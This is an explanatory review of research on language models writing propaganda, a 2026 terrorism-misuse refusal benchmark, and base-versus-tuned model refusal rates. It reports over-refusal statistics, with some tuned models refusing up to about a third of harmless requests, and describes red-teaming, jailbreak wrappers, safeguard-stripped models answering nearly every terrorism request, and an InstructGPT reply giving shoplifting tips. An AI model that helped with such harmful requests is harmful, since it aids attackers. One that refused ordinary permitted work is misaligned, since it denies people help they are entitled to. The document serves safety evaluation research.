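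As part of the research for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether larger models wrote more believable stories. They had three sizes of GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* report about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. In the first round they picked the best few stories by hand, and the study's *Appendix* (2020) says they rejected stories that had bad grammar or factual errors or strayed off topic. About 500 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged each model's stories. They found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time, while the two larger models' stories roughly matched the real article, at around 75%.

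Hand-picking stories hides how often a model fails, so Kreps and McCain ran another round without it. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The combined score, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, which suggested that publishing the largest model would add little to the risk.

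The readers' comments help explain why the scores were so similar. Many people noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it. However, every story in that round started from the first sentence of the same article, so the scores may not apply to other subjects.

Readers had similar trouble with short texts. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) gave 697 people true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, some written by Twitter users and some by GPT-3. The participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. They did recognise most of the false tweets, scoring 0.92 on those by people and 0.89 on those by GPT-3, according to a summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election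 disinformation operations*. The difference was small but statistically significant.

### Whether the text changed readers' minds

Believing that a story is genuine does not mean being moved by it. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, reported on three experiments with GPT-2 news stories. Readers were largely unable to distinguish machine-written text from human text, but reading it did little to change their views on foreign policy. (Brundage worked for OpenAI, which also provided early access to the model.)

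This is good evidence that text can be fluent without persuading, but it is a weak test of propaganda. GPT-2 wrote the cargo ship stories as continuations of a straight news report, and nobody had prompted it to argue for anything. Respondents then answered broad questions, such as how serious a threat North Korea's nuclear programme posed to the United States, and one slightly odd news story was unlikely to change many of their answers.

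In 2021, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rated GPT-3 on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 needed the least help with writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. It did well at expanding a headline into a story and reasonably well at rewriting news with a slant. It could also imitate QAnon posts and, with a human operator, could within minutes produce messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups.

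The remaining task was persuasion. In a survey of 1,171 Americans, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled after respondents read five short GPT-3 messages on the subject, according to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*. CSET's researchers had chosen the messages, so the result reflects the work of a person and a model together. It also doesn't show whether a human propagandist would have done better.

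Goldstein, Chao and colleagues made that comparison in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave the base version of GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style. They generated three articles per topic, 18 in all, without selecting for quality.

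The team also summarized each original in a one-sentence thesis, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took part. As a control, each person first gave an opinion on four of the theses without reading anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and gave an opinion on those theses.

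| What respondents had read on the topic | Share agreeing with the thesis |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that failed to make the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

Real propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and GPT-3's articles raised it by about five-sixths as much, with almost no human effort. Removing the two articles that missed the point, or improving the prompt's English, made the remaining gap statistically insignificant. The 52.7% figure for the best articles needs more caution, because Goldstein and colleagues chose them using the respondents' own answers, and articles chosen that way have usually benefited from some luck. The real propaganda had only one article per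 topic, so it got no such advantage.

The contrast with the GPT-2 experiments probably has as much to do with the questions as with the models. Few Americans can have had a settled opinion about Saudi funding for the border wall, and agreeing with the claim minutes after reading it is closer to picking up a false fact than to changing one's politics. The human-written propaganda used for comparison wasn't strong either, since only 38.7% of respondents found it trustworthy.

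Goldstein and colleagues think their estimates may be too low, because newer models write better and a real campaign could show people many articles on the same theme. But a campaign might also have less effect than estimated, because people outside a survey can stop reading after the headline and also see articles that contradict the propaganda.

### Writing and distribution

The survey experiments all supplied an audience, which propagandists would have to find for themselves. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a joint report by CSET, OpenAI and Stanford researchers, lists four conditions for using a language model in an influence operation: the model must exist, propagandists must have reliable access to it, they must be able to spread its output, and the text must affect somebody. The report describes its subject as inherently speculative.

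Sceptics argue that the main constraint on a propaganda campaign is spreading the text. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which interfered in the 2016 American election, already had plenty of people who could write posts. A campaign also needs accounts that look real, followers, and a way to continue when a platform starts deleting its accounts. According to Solaiman and colleagues, platforms rely heavily on signals outside the text, such as shared internet addresses, the timing of posts and the connections between accounts. Those signals can expose a campaign whether people or machines write its posts. CSET therefore advised defenders to target fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of trying to determine who wrote a message. Its 2021 study also accepted that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole Russian agency, according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from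 text-generating AI* (2021).

Such an operation may not need to persuade people. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* points out that the Russian agency was trying to entrench attitudes people already had. If so, an experiment that measures changes of opinion could miss most of the effect, and the amount of text might matter more than how well it is written.

Goldstein and colleagues accept that distribution is important but argue that cheaper writing helps with it too. Money saved on writers can pay for fake accounts and plausible news sites, and articles that all differ in wording are harder to recognise as one campaign. *Generative propaganda* compares articles from DC Weekly, a website in a real state-backed disinformation campaign, before and after its operators adopted AI tools. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. This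 is stronger evidence than any of the laboratory experiments that what propagandists can do has changed. It doesn't refute the sceptics, though, because a site can publish more without gaining readers.

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concludes that small language models, which suit groups that value deniability, can already fully automate the production of influence content. The models maintained stable political personas across many discussions. Detectors might be able to use this stability to identify them, since people are less consistent.

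### Terrorism-related requests in 2026

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long out of date, and whether their successors refuse to write propaganda and fake news now matters more than whether they can. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested for refusals across a much wider range of activities than propaganda. Its director, Adam Hadley, described the pilot of its benchmark in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

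The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight and four were closed, or available only through the developer's own service. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation listed. Testers made each request once, without follow-up questions or tricks to get around a refusal. They gave a harmful purpose, a harmless one such as research, or no purpose.

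The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. Graders judged that around a third of all responses gave real help beyond the results of an ordinary web search. Compliance rose from 17% when the user declared a harmful aim to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning with AI agents.

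Whether a model was open or closed mattered less than one might expect. CTC Sentinel gives no separate average for each group, but the safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Two open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed stood out most, complying with 89% and 100% of requests. They also lower the overall refusal rate. If every model contributed about the same number of responses, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time.

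Unlike base models, these stripped models keep their instruction tuning, so a user can simply ask for something, whereas McGuffie and Newhouse had to show GPT-3 the kind of text they wanted. This would make the stripped models easier for an unskilled person to use than GPT-3 was, even if models' knowledge and abilities had not improved since then.

Hadley calls all the pilot's figures lower bounds because a determined user would try again after a refusal. This is fair for persistent attackers, but the scoring raises the numbers. It counts every compliant answer as assistance to terrorism, even when the user claims to be a researcher, and some real researchers would have good reason to ask. Hadley also runs the benchmark and uses its results to argue for more such testing. The article gives no separate figure for propaganda, and the graders did not test whether any of the text would persuade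 a reader.

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin made a similar sceptical case about terrorism in the same journal earlier in 2026. They argued that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, simple tools. Hadley agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is cheap and simple, and no company can withdraw it. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those cases show that some attackers use AI, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

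## Whether base models comply with or refuse harmful requests

Base models often refuse harmful requests even though they have no safeguards, and much of what they write is neither an answer nor a refusal. The stripped models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, by contrast, complied with nearly every request because someone had removed their safeguards. Three base models tested in 2024 refused about half of a set of harmful requests on average, and two newer ones comply almost as rarely as their tuned versions. Such figures depend heavily on how the tester poses the request and scores the reply.

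### Posing the request

If a tester gives the base model only the request, the model may write more requests instead of a reply, as with the moon-landing prompt. A refusal would be an odd continuation because the text has no second speaker who could refuse.

Testers more often put a label such as "User" before the request and "Assistant" after it. These labels make a reply the likely continuation, but what the training text associates with assistants also influences that reply. If the second label named a gangster's henchman, the model would probably predict a less scrupulous reply.

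Testers can also prompt a base model with the tuned version's chat template, but this works only if the base model's training data included something similar. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small Chinese base model, worked with its template without trouble. Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until the testers changed the template's labels.

Worked examples in the prompt make a base model's answers more coherent, but they can also lead it to refuse. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared several prompts on the same base models. Its prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful and harmless assistant and then gives a few requests with polished answers. ChatGPT graded the replies to 200 hostile or malicious requests on a scale from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The base version of Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with a bare template, 1.97 with a few plain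 examples, 4.29 with URIAL's usual three examples and 4.97 with eight. Meta's tuned version scored 5.00.

URIAL's prompt itself discourages harmful answers, though. In one of its three examples, a user asks for help with hurting a friend, and the assistant explains what is wrong with the request and suggests something constructive. The opening description, which Lin and colleagues adapted from Llama-2's chat version, also says that the assistant may refuse. When they kept the description but cut the examples to a single one about renewable energy, the larger Llama-2-70B still scored 4.88, so it evidently didn't need to see a refusal. Without the description, neither model scored above 2.2. This is fairly good evidence that both gave many harmful answers when nothing in the prompt discouraged them, although the safety score doesn't directly measure how often they complied.

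Harmless examples in a prompt can also change how often a model complies with a harmful request. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave tuned models prompts containing examples of both harmless and harmful requests, all answered helpfully. Adding harmless examples made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 31B comply less often with a final harmful request. It made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B comply very slightly more often and had no significant effect on Olmo 3.1 32B. In an earlier Olmo checkpoint, which had gone through instruction tuning but not DPO, harmless examples raised compliance. Dai and Patel didn't test base models, so it is unclear how harmless few-shot examples affect them.

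Lin and colleagues also offer a reason why a prompt can have so much influence. They generated replies with the chat version of Llama-2 and checked how highly the base version ranked each token. The base version ranked the token first 78% of the time and in its top three 92% of the time. The two versions differed most in the opening words, and the tokens on which they differed included "cannot", "sorry" and "However". A prompt that makes an apologetic opening more likely may therefore be enough to produce a refusal.

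But the base version was always given the chat version's words up to that point, and once a refusal has begun, the two versions can easily predict the same next words. Also, four-fifths of the requests were harmless. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the base version would have started refusing without the chat version's words.

### Scoring the reply

The simplest way to score replies is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count everything else as compliance. According to *CompOrca* (2026), most studies use the same thirteen opening phrases from a 2023 paper, often unchanged. Phrase matching works fairly well for tuned models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it agreed with the consensus of three human readers on 90% of replies, while WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, agreed on 96%.

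Base models are harder to evaluate because they produce many kinds of text besides compliance and refusal. Suppose a tester sends a base model 100 harmful requests and gets the replies below. The numbers are invented, but each kind of reply occurs in practice.

| Kind of reply | Number | Compliance by phrase matching? | Compliance by a judge that looks for refusals? | Compliance by a judge that looks for attempts? |
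|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with a stock phrase | 30 | no | no | no |
| Refuses in other words | 15 | yes | no | no |
| Repeats the request or invents new ones | 25 | yes | yes | no |
| Drifts off the subject | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Attempts the task | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Compliance rate** | **100** | **70%** | **55%** | **20%** |

If the tester discards the 35 replies that are neither refusals nor attempts, the rate becomes 20 out of 65, or 31%. Dai and Patel count every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, which would give 55% here. Their method is reasonable for tuned models, which nearly always either answer or refuse, but it would make this base model look almost three times as compliant as it is.

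A judge model can classify replies by their content instead of by particular phrases, provided that rules for difficult cases are set in advance. Under the written rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a reply counts as compliance if it opens with a disclaimer but then provides the harmful material, or if it is a fictional story that contains the harmful specifics. A reply that stays on the subject but leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal. Ambiguous replies count as neither but stay in the total, which lowers both the compliance and refusal rates.

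Judge models are usually accurate when researchers check them on ordinary replies from tuned models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge model agreed with the human verdict in 95 of 100 cases on whether the tested model had complied. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports 98% accuracy on 120 replies, half of them edge cases such as "soft" refusals that offer advice on something else.

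Automatic judges do much worse on unusual text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with it on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement, but its counts are clear.) The replies came from attacks on tuned models, and one method drew up to 10,000 samples per request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. The share of false alarms should be lower in an ordinary test. But the paper attributes much of the problem to replies that differ from those used to validate the judges, and a base model's rambling output also differs from them.

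Judges differ both in accuracy and in what they count as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common scoring methods to the same 1,040 replies from two tuned Llama models under an automated attack. The attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the method. One classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3, while another ranked them in the opposite order. Human labels showed little difference between the two models.

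Two scoring methods can also report similar totals but disagree about individual replies. The human reader in that study counted 48 successful attacks and OpenAI's moderation classifier counted 58, but only 13 were in both counts. Many of the others the classifier counted were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Phrase matching found 41 of the reader's 48, but also counted 27 that the reader had rejected.

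Human labelling has its own problems. The labels came from one person, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Labellers also need a rule for whether poor-quality replies count as harmful. Those who worked on *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, as long as the model had clearly tried to help. Wan and colleagues did the same for weapons and hacking, but they counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. Of the 76 papers they reviewed on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), 23 did not define harm.

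### Human attackers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic experiment that compared base and tuned models. In it, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. Each worker chose a subject and usually talked to the model for one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Afterwards the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

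The workers didn't know which of four kinds of model they were talking to. The "plain" model was a base model with one sample conversation in its prompt. The "prompted" model was shaped by 14 conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third kind generated 16 replies and offered the two that a separate model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained through RLHF using the same scoring model. Each kind came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters.

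The crowdworkers were about equally successful at attacking the plain and prompted models. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same 14 conversations had made models less toxic in their earlier tests. It also contrasts with URIAL's results, even though Lin and colleagues took half of their 200 hostile requests from this collection of attacks. Lin and colleagues sent each request once, whereas the crowdworkers could change their approach after seeing a reply. Prompting may not work well against a person who keeps trying.

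Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, according to the scoring model, while plain and prompted models showed no such trend. However, RLHF had trained the models to do well on that same score, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The models that picked from 16 replies were the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues thought this was often because the models gave evasive answers.

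Three other people then reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations. Their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker's rating was left out. The workers' ratings are therefore only a rough guide. The study is also dated, since its models are far weaker than current ones and their training data contained no ChatGPT replies.

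### Base models that refused

By 2024, researchers commonly assumed that models learned to refuse only during tuning. A group of interpretability researchers tested this with 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench test set. They compared the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B with their chat versions, using Vicuna 7B as the chat version of LLaMA. The models always chose the most probable next token, and the researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase from a list of common refusals.

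On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions 90%. The researchers also read replies to check the scoring. Phrase matching probably missed some refusals, particularly from the base models, whose wording varied more. The other 52% of base model replies included repetition and nonsense, so not all of them complied with the request.

The refusals differed between models. Many from Qwen and Gemma sounded like those of a chat model. LLaMA 1 tended to refuse in a short, blunt sentence, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 also produced what the researchers called "incompetent refusals", which were replies claiming not to understand the request or not to know how to carry it out. These can count as refusals in a test that only measures whether the model helped, but they are not evidence of any objection.

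The group also ran the test on Pythia 12B, which refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only user and assistant labels. When they added the short introduction that Vicuna normally receives, which describes a chat with an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, Pythia refused every request, often on the grounds of incompetence. The introduction does not mention safety or refusing. Such a large change from two harmless sentences is a good reason not to put much weight on any single refusal rate for a base model, including the 48%.

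The researchers also compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and treated the average difference as a representation of refusal. Strengthening this representation made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and could make them refuse harmless ones too. In Qwen and Gemma, the representation from the chat version also worked in the base version, and suppressing it almost eliminated the base model's refusals. For those two families, tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already created. In LLaMA 1, strengthening the representation still produced refusals, but suppressing it did not stop the base model from refusing.

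*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the work on which this experiment built, had already found that base and chat versions represent harmful requests in a similar way. Yet it states that base models do not refuse them. The two positions are easier to reconcile in light of the prompts. The earlier work gave base models the bare instruction, with no label for an assistant, while the later experiment supplied a speaker who could refuse. A base model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in both cases but produce a refusal only when the text calls for a reply. (None of this shows what the models know about the subjects they refuse to discuss.)

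### Where the refusals come from

The result started a dispute about whether these were really base models. Some critics suspected that the refusals came from assistant transcripts. Web text collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 includes many of its conversations, and some developers, such as the Olmo team, also add instruction data before tuning begins. Such data contains refusals. *CompOrca* had a judge model label a corpus of 4.2 million instruction examples five times. All five passes agreed that 54,004 answers (1.3%) failed to comply with the request, and they disagreed about another 168,157 (4%). If a developer puts the corpus into pretraining, 54,004 examples is more than enough to teach a model the pattern.

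Chatbot transcripts can also contaminate safety tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, overlaps with some safety evaluations. If a base model was trained on those conversations, its training data may include the test requests along with ChatGPT's replies.

Other critics pointed to filtering and synthetic text as possible causes of the refusals. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content. If a developer removes most passages in which someone answers a harmful request, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining responses to such requests. Qwen2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to write some of its training text and had mixed in instruction data, and the critics thought Qwen 1.5 might have been trained similarly.

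The simplest explanation for base models' refusals is that people often refuse requests in web text. They say that they are sorry, that they can't help or that they don't know how. A base model that has learned to predict such text could refuse even if its training data contained no chatbot conversations.

LLaMA 1 is evidence that base models can refuse harmful requests without being trained on ChatGPT transcripts. It refused about half the requests, although Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT's release and the rest of its data, such as books and code, was unlikely to include chatbot refusals. Pythia's training data, a public collection called the Pile, dates from 2020 and so contains no ChatGPT output. Neither model seems to have had the synthetic data or safety filtering that the critics blamed for the behaviour of Qwen and Gemma. One critic withdrew the objection after considering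 the LLaMA 1 result.

LLaMA 1's refusal style also fits the ordinary-refusals account, since a person on a forum is more likely to say "I don't know how" than to explain the ethics of a request at length. The polished refusals from Qwen and Gemma suggest that newer base models have learned their refusal style from assistants. This does not show that learning from assistants made them refuse more often, since LLaMA 1's refusal rate was close to the average for all three models.

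Pythia's 13% refusal rate is harder to interpret. It could mean that ordinary web text produces only occasional refusals and that something else raised the rate in the other models. But LLaMA 1's training data also predates ChatGPT, so ChatGPT transcripts can't explain why it refused so much more often than Pythia. Pythia is also a weak model that often wrote nonsense, and a model has to be fairly coherent to refuse. Nobody in the dispute had counted the refusals in the training data or trained two otherwise identical models with and without them.

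Later experiments show that developers can deliberately make a base model more likely to refuse. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) took web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful and used a model to rewrite them as dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. To make the dialogues more varied and realistic, the researchers replaced the "User" and "Assistant" labels with names or occupations.

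*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested a related method, which adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Without these reflections, a base model produced harmful completions in 9.9% of tests. Two versions of the method lowered this to 2.9% and 1.0% before any fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found a corresponding change inside base models. The earlier safety data entered training, the easier it became to tell safe and unsafe text apart. These results make contamination a plausible influence on newer models, since it would work in the same way by accident, but they don't show how large its effect is.

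### Base and tuned models in 2026

*How I Aligned Your Model* provides the most useful recent comparison. It tested base and tuned checkpoints of five open model families on the same requests. The table shows the percentage of replies a judge considered harmful on two of the tests. One uses multilingual red-teaming requests from the Aya project, and the other uses the 315 English requests in the MultiJail test set.

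| Model | Aya, base | Aya, tuned | MultiJail, base | MultiJail, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 8.9* | 1.6 |
| Apertus | 12.2 | 0.7 | 4.8* | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 7.0* | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

*More than half of the replies ran on until they reached the length limit.

As expected, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and the first Apertus give harmful answers several times as often as the tuned versions, but the highest rate among the base models is about 20%. Those three base models did not often refuse harmless requests, so refusals probably account for only some of their other replies. On several tests, the judge was able to score fewer than half of their replies.

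Unscorable replies can make a base model look safe. Base Llama 3.1 had a compliance rate of 0% on XSTest, which includes 200 unsafe requests. That rate is hardly credible, because the same model had the highest compliance rate on the Aya requests. On another test, in 44 languages, the first Apertus appeared to comply less often before tuning (3.1%) than after (10.5%), but the base figure includes languages with fewer than 30 scored replies.

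*How I Aligned Your Model* describes base checkpoints in general as permissive, with almost no refusals, but the last two rows of the table don't fit this description. The base version of Apertus 1.5 refused 30% of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, compared with 4% for the tuned version. Base Qwen3.5 refused 28% of another set of harmless prompts, while the other four base models refused between 2% and 4%. Both were therefore refusing, not just failing to answer. Assistant text in the pretraining data is a likely cause, but the paper does not test this.

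Qwen3.5 also shows that a model can refuse more harmful requests than another without producing much less toxic text. Its base version was far less likely than Llama 3.1 to comply with a harmful request, but it scored 45.7 on a multilingual test of toxic continuations, close to Llama 3.1's 48.2.

Tuned models vary almost as much as base models do. The next table gives results from the same work for 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. It shows the percentage of these requests that each model answered harmfully, in English and in translation, and the percentage of closely matched harmless requests that it refused.

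| Tuned model | Harmful requests answered, English | Harmful requests answered, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

Olmo matched GPT-OSS on the English test but answered almost one in seven of the translated requests. GPT-OSS and Apertus 1.5 achieved their low rates partly by refusing many harmless requests too, while Qwen3.5 refused few on this test. On a second set of harmless requests, however, Qwen3.5 refused 17%. Human reviewers thought that about a third of the supposedly harmless prompts they checked were not clearly harmless, so the last column probably overstates how often the models refuse harmless requests.

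These rates come from a strict judge model. When two other judge models scored a sample of replies from Apertus and Llama 3.1, their agreement with the first judge on harmful requests was only 0.40 and 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted many partial or dual-use answers that the first judge had marked as harmful, but they mostly agreed with it about which changes in training made a model safer.

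The rates also describe a single attempt. With ten standard wrappers (text designed to get around refusals), tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer in 19% of attempts, but at least one of the ten attempts succeeded for 60% of the requests. Qwen3.5-9B gave a harmful answer to only 4% of requests after ten attempts.

Some tuned models comply with most harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a tuned model from the company Mistral, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. That is a far higher rate than any base model had in the comparison above, although the requests and scoring were different. Mistral has not published its tuning data, so outsiders can't tell whether the data contained too few refusals or whether training the model to be helpful weakened its learned tendency to refuse.

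## Instruction tuning without safety examples

A tuned Mistral model complied with about 70% of harmful requests, which raises the possibility that tuning can make a model more dangerous than its base model. Instruction tuning on data without refusals probably makes a model more likely to attempt harmful requests, and its attempts are likely to be clearer and more complete. According to this amplification hypothesis, training a model only to be helpful makes its existing hazardous knowledge easier to use.

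The hypothesis concerns the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer, which is the product of two probabilities:

*P*(useful answer) = *P*(attempt) × *P*(useful, given an attempt)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the two combine.

| Model | Requests attempted | Attempts that are useful | Requests that get a useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Helpful-only | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
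| Safety-tuned | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |

Here the helpful-only model gives useful harmful answers almost seven times as often as the base model. It attempts 1.9 times as many requests, and each attempt is 3.5 times as likely to be useful, so a study that measured only compliance would miss most of the increase. The safety-tuned model is the safest of the three only because it refuses. If users got around its refusals often enough that it attempted more than about 14% of requests, it would give useful harmful answers more often than the base model.

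The base model's 10% rate of useful answers also depends on elicitation. If few-shot prompting raised its attempts to 80% of requests and the useful share of those attempts to 40%, it would give a useful answer to 32% of requests. The helpful-only model's advantage would then shrink from almost sevenfold to about twofold.

A direct test would take one base model, tune one copy only for helpfulness and another with refusals added, and give all three the same harmful requests. It would prompt the base model well and score both compliance and usefulness. Published experiments tend to cover only part of this. *Safety Pretraining*, for instance, reports that an ordinary base model, before any tuning, gave harmful completions for 44% of unsafe prompts. But refusals made up about 10% of the instruction data used next, so the tuned models were not helpful-only.

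### Toxic text on request

The InstructGPT experiments of 2022 included the untuned model, GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with an instruction to be polite and respectful, with no instruction, and with an instruction to be as offensive as possible. Perspective scored one continuation per prompt. The table shows average toxicity for the largest models, including a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

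| Model | Told to be respectful | No instruction | Told to be toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.285 |
| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations | 0.199 | 0.211 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3 without an instruction, but it was less toxic when told to be respectful. Human ratings of continuations of 1,729 of the prompts supported both findings. Tuning mainly made the model more responsive to instructions. GPT-3's average toxicity score varied by about 0.05 across the three conditions, while InstructGPT's varied by 0.20.

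This is a limited kind of amplification, in which the tuned model was more likely than its base to produce harmful output on request, and better at doing so. The effect did not grow steadily with size. When told to be toxic, the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.512, compared with 0.261 for GPT-3 of the same size, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version scored only 0.263, compared with 0.250 for its GPT-3 counterpart.

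Reinforcement learning seems to have done more than the demonstrations to make the model follow instructions to be toxic. The model trained only on demonstrations was less toxic than GPT-3 even when given those instructions. But raters judged its continuations the worst fit for the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken text.

InstructGPT's developers chose to prioritise helpfulness during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, although they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. As a result, the model tended to follow harmful instructions, which the developers described as perhaps its greatest limitation. In one published example, the prompt asked how to shoplift without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with four more questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT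 warned that no method was guaranteed and then gave a paragraph of tips. The developers chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often the two models differ in this way.

The toxicity scores are weaker evidence about danger in general, because writing insults requires little knowledge. They may also exaggerate the effect of tuning, since GPT-3 users could already get abusive text by starting a prompt with abuse. InstructGPT made this easier because, when told to be toxic, it wrote very toxic text even after mild openings.

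### What a few hundred refusals change

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a small number of safety examples could change a model tuned for helpfulness. They trained three base models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on 20,000 examples each from Alpaca, a public set of machine-written instructions and answers. They then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added.

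The team made the safety examples from 2,000 questions drawn at random from Anthropic's collection of crowdworker attacks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe replies, mostly refusals, which the team then reviewed.

The team tested the models on several kinds of request:

- 100 malicious instructions and 100 harmful questions
- 178 instructions to write hateful text and 40 on controversial subjects such as immigration
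- 100 instructions to justify physically dangerous advice, each paired with a safe version
- 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to "shoot" a photo
- 50 ordinary Alpaca instructions held back from training

The researchers scored harmfulness with OpenAI's moderation classifier and with a model trained to predict the crowdworkers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the researchers also compared pairs of replies without knowing which model had written each one.

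Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Those larger amounts made up 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data, in line with the paper's headline figure of 3%. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

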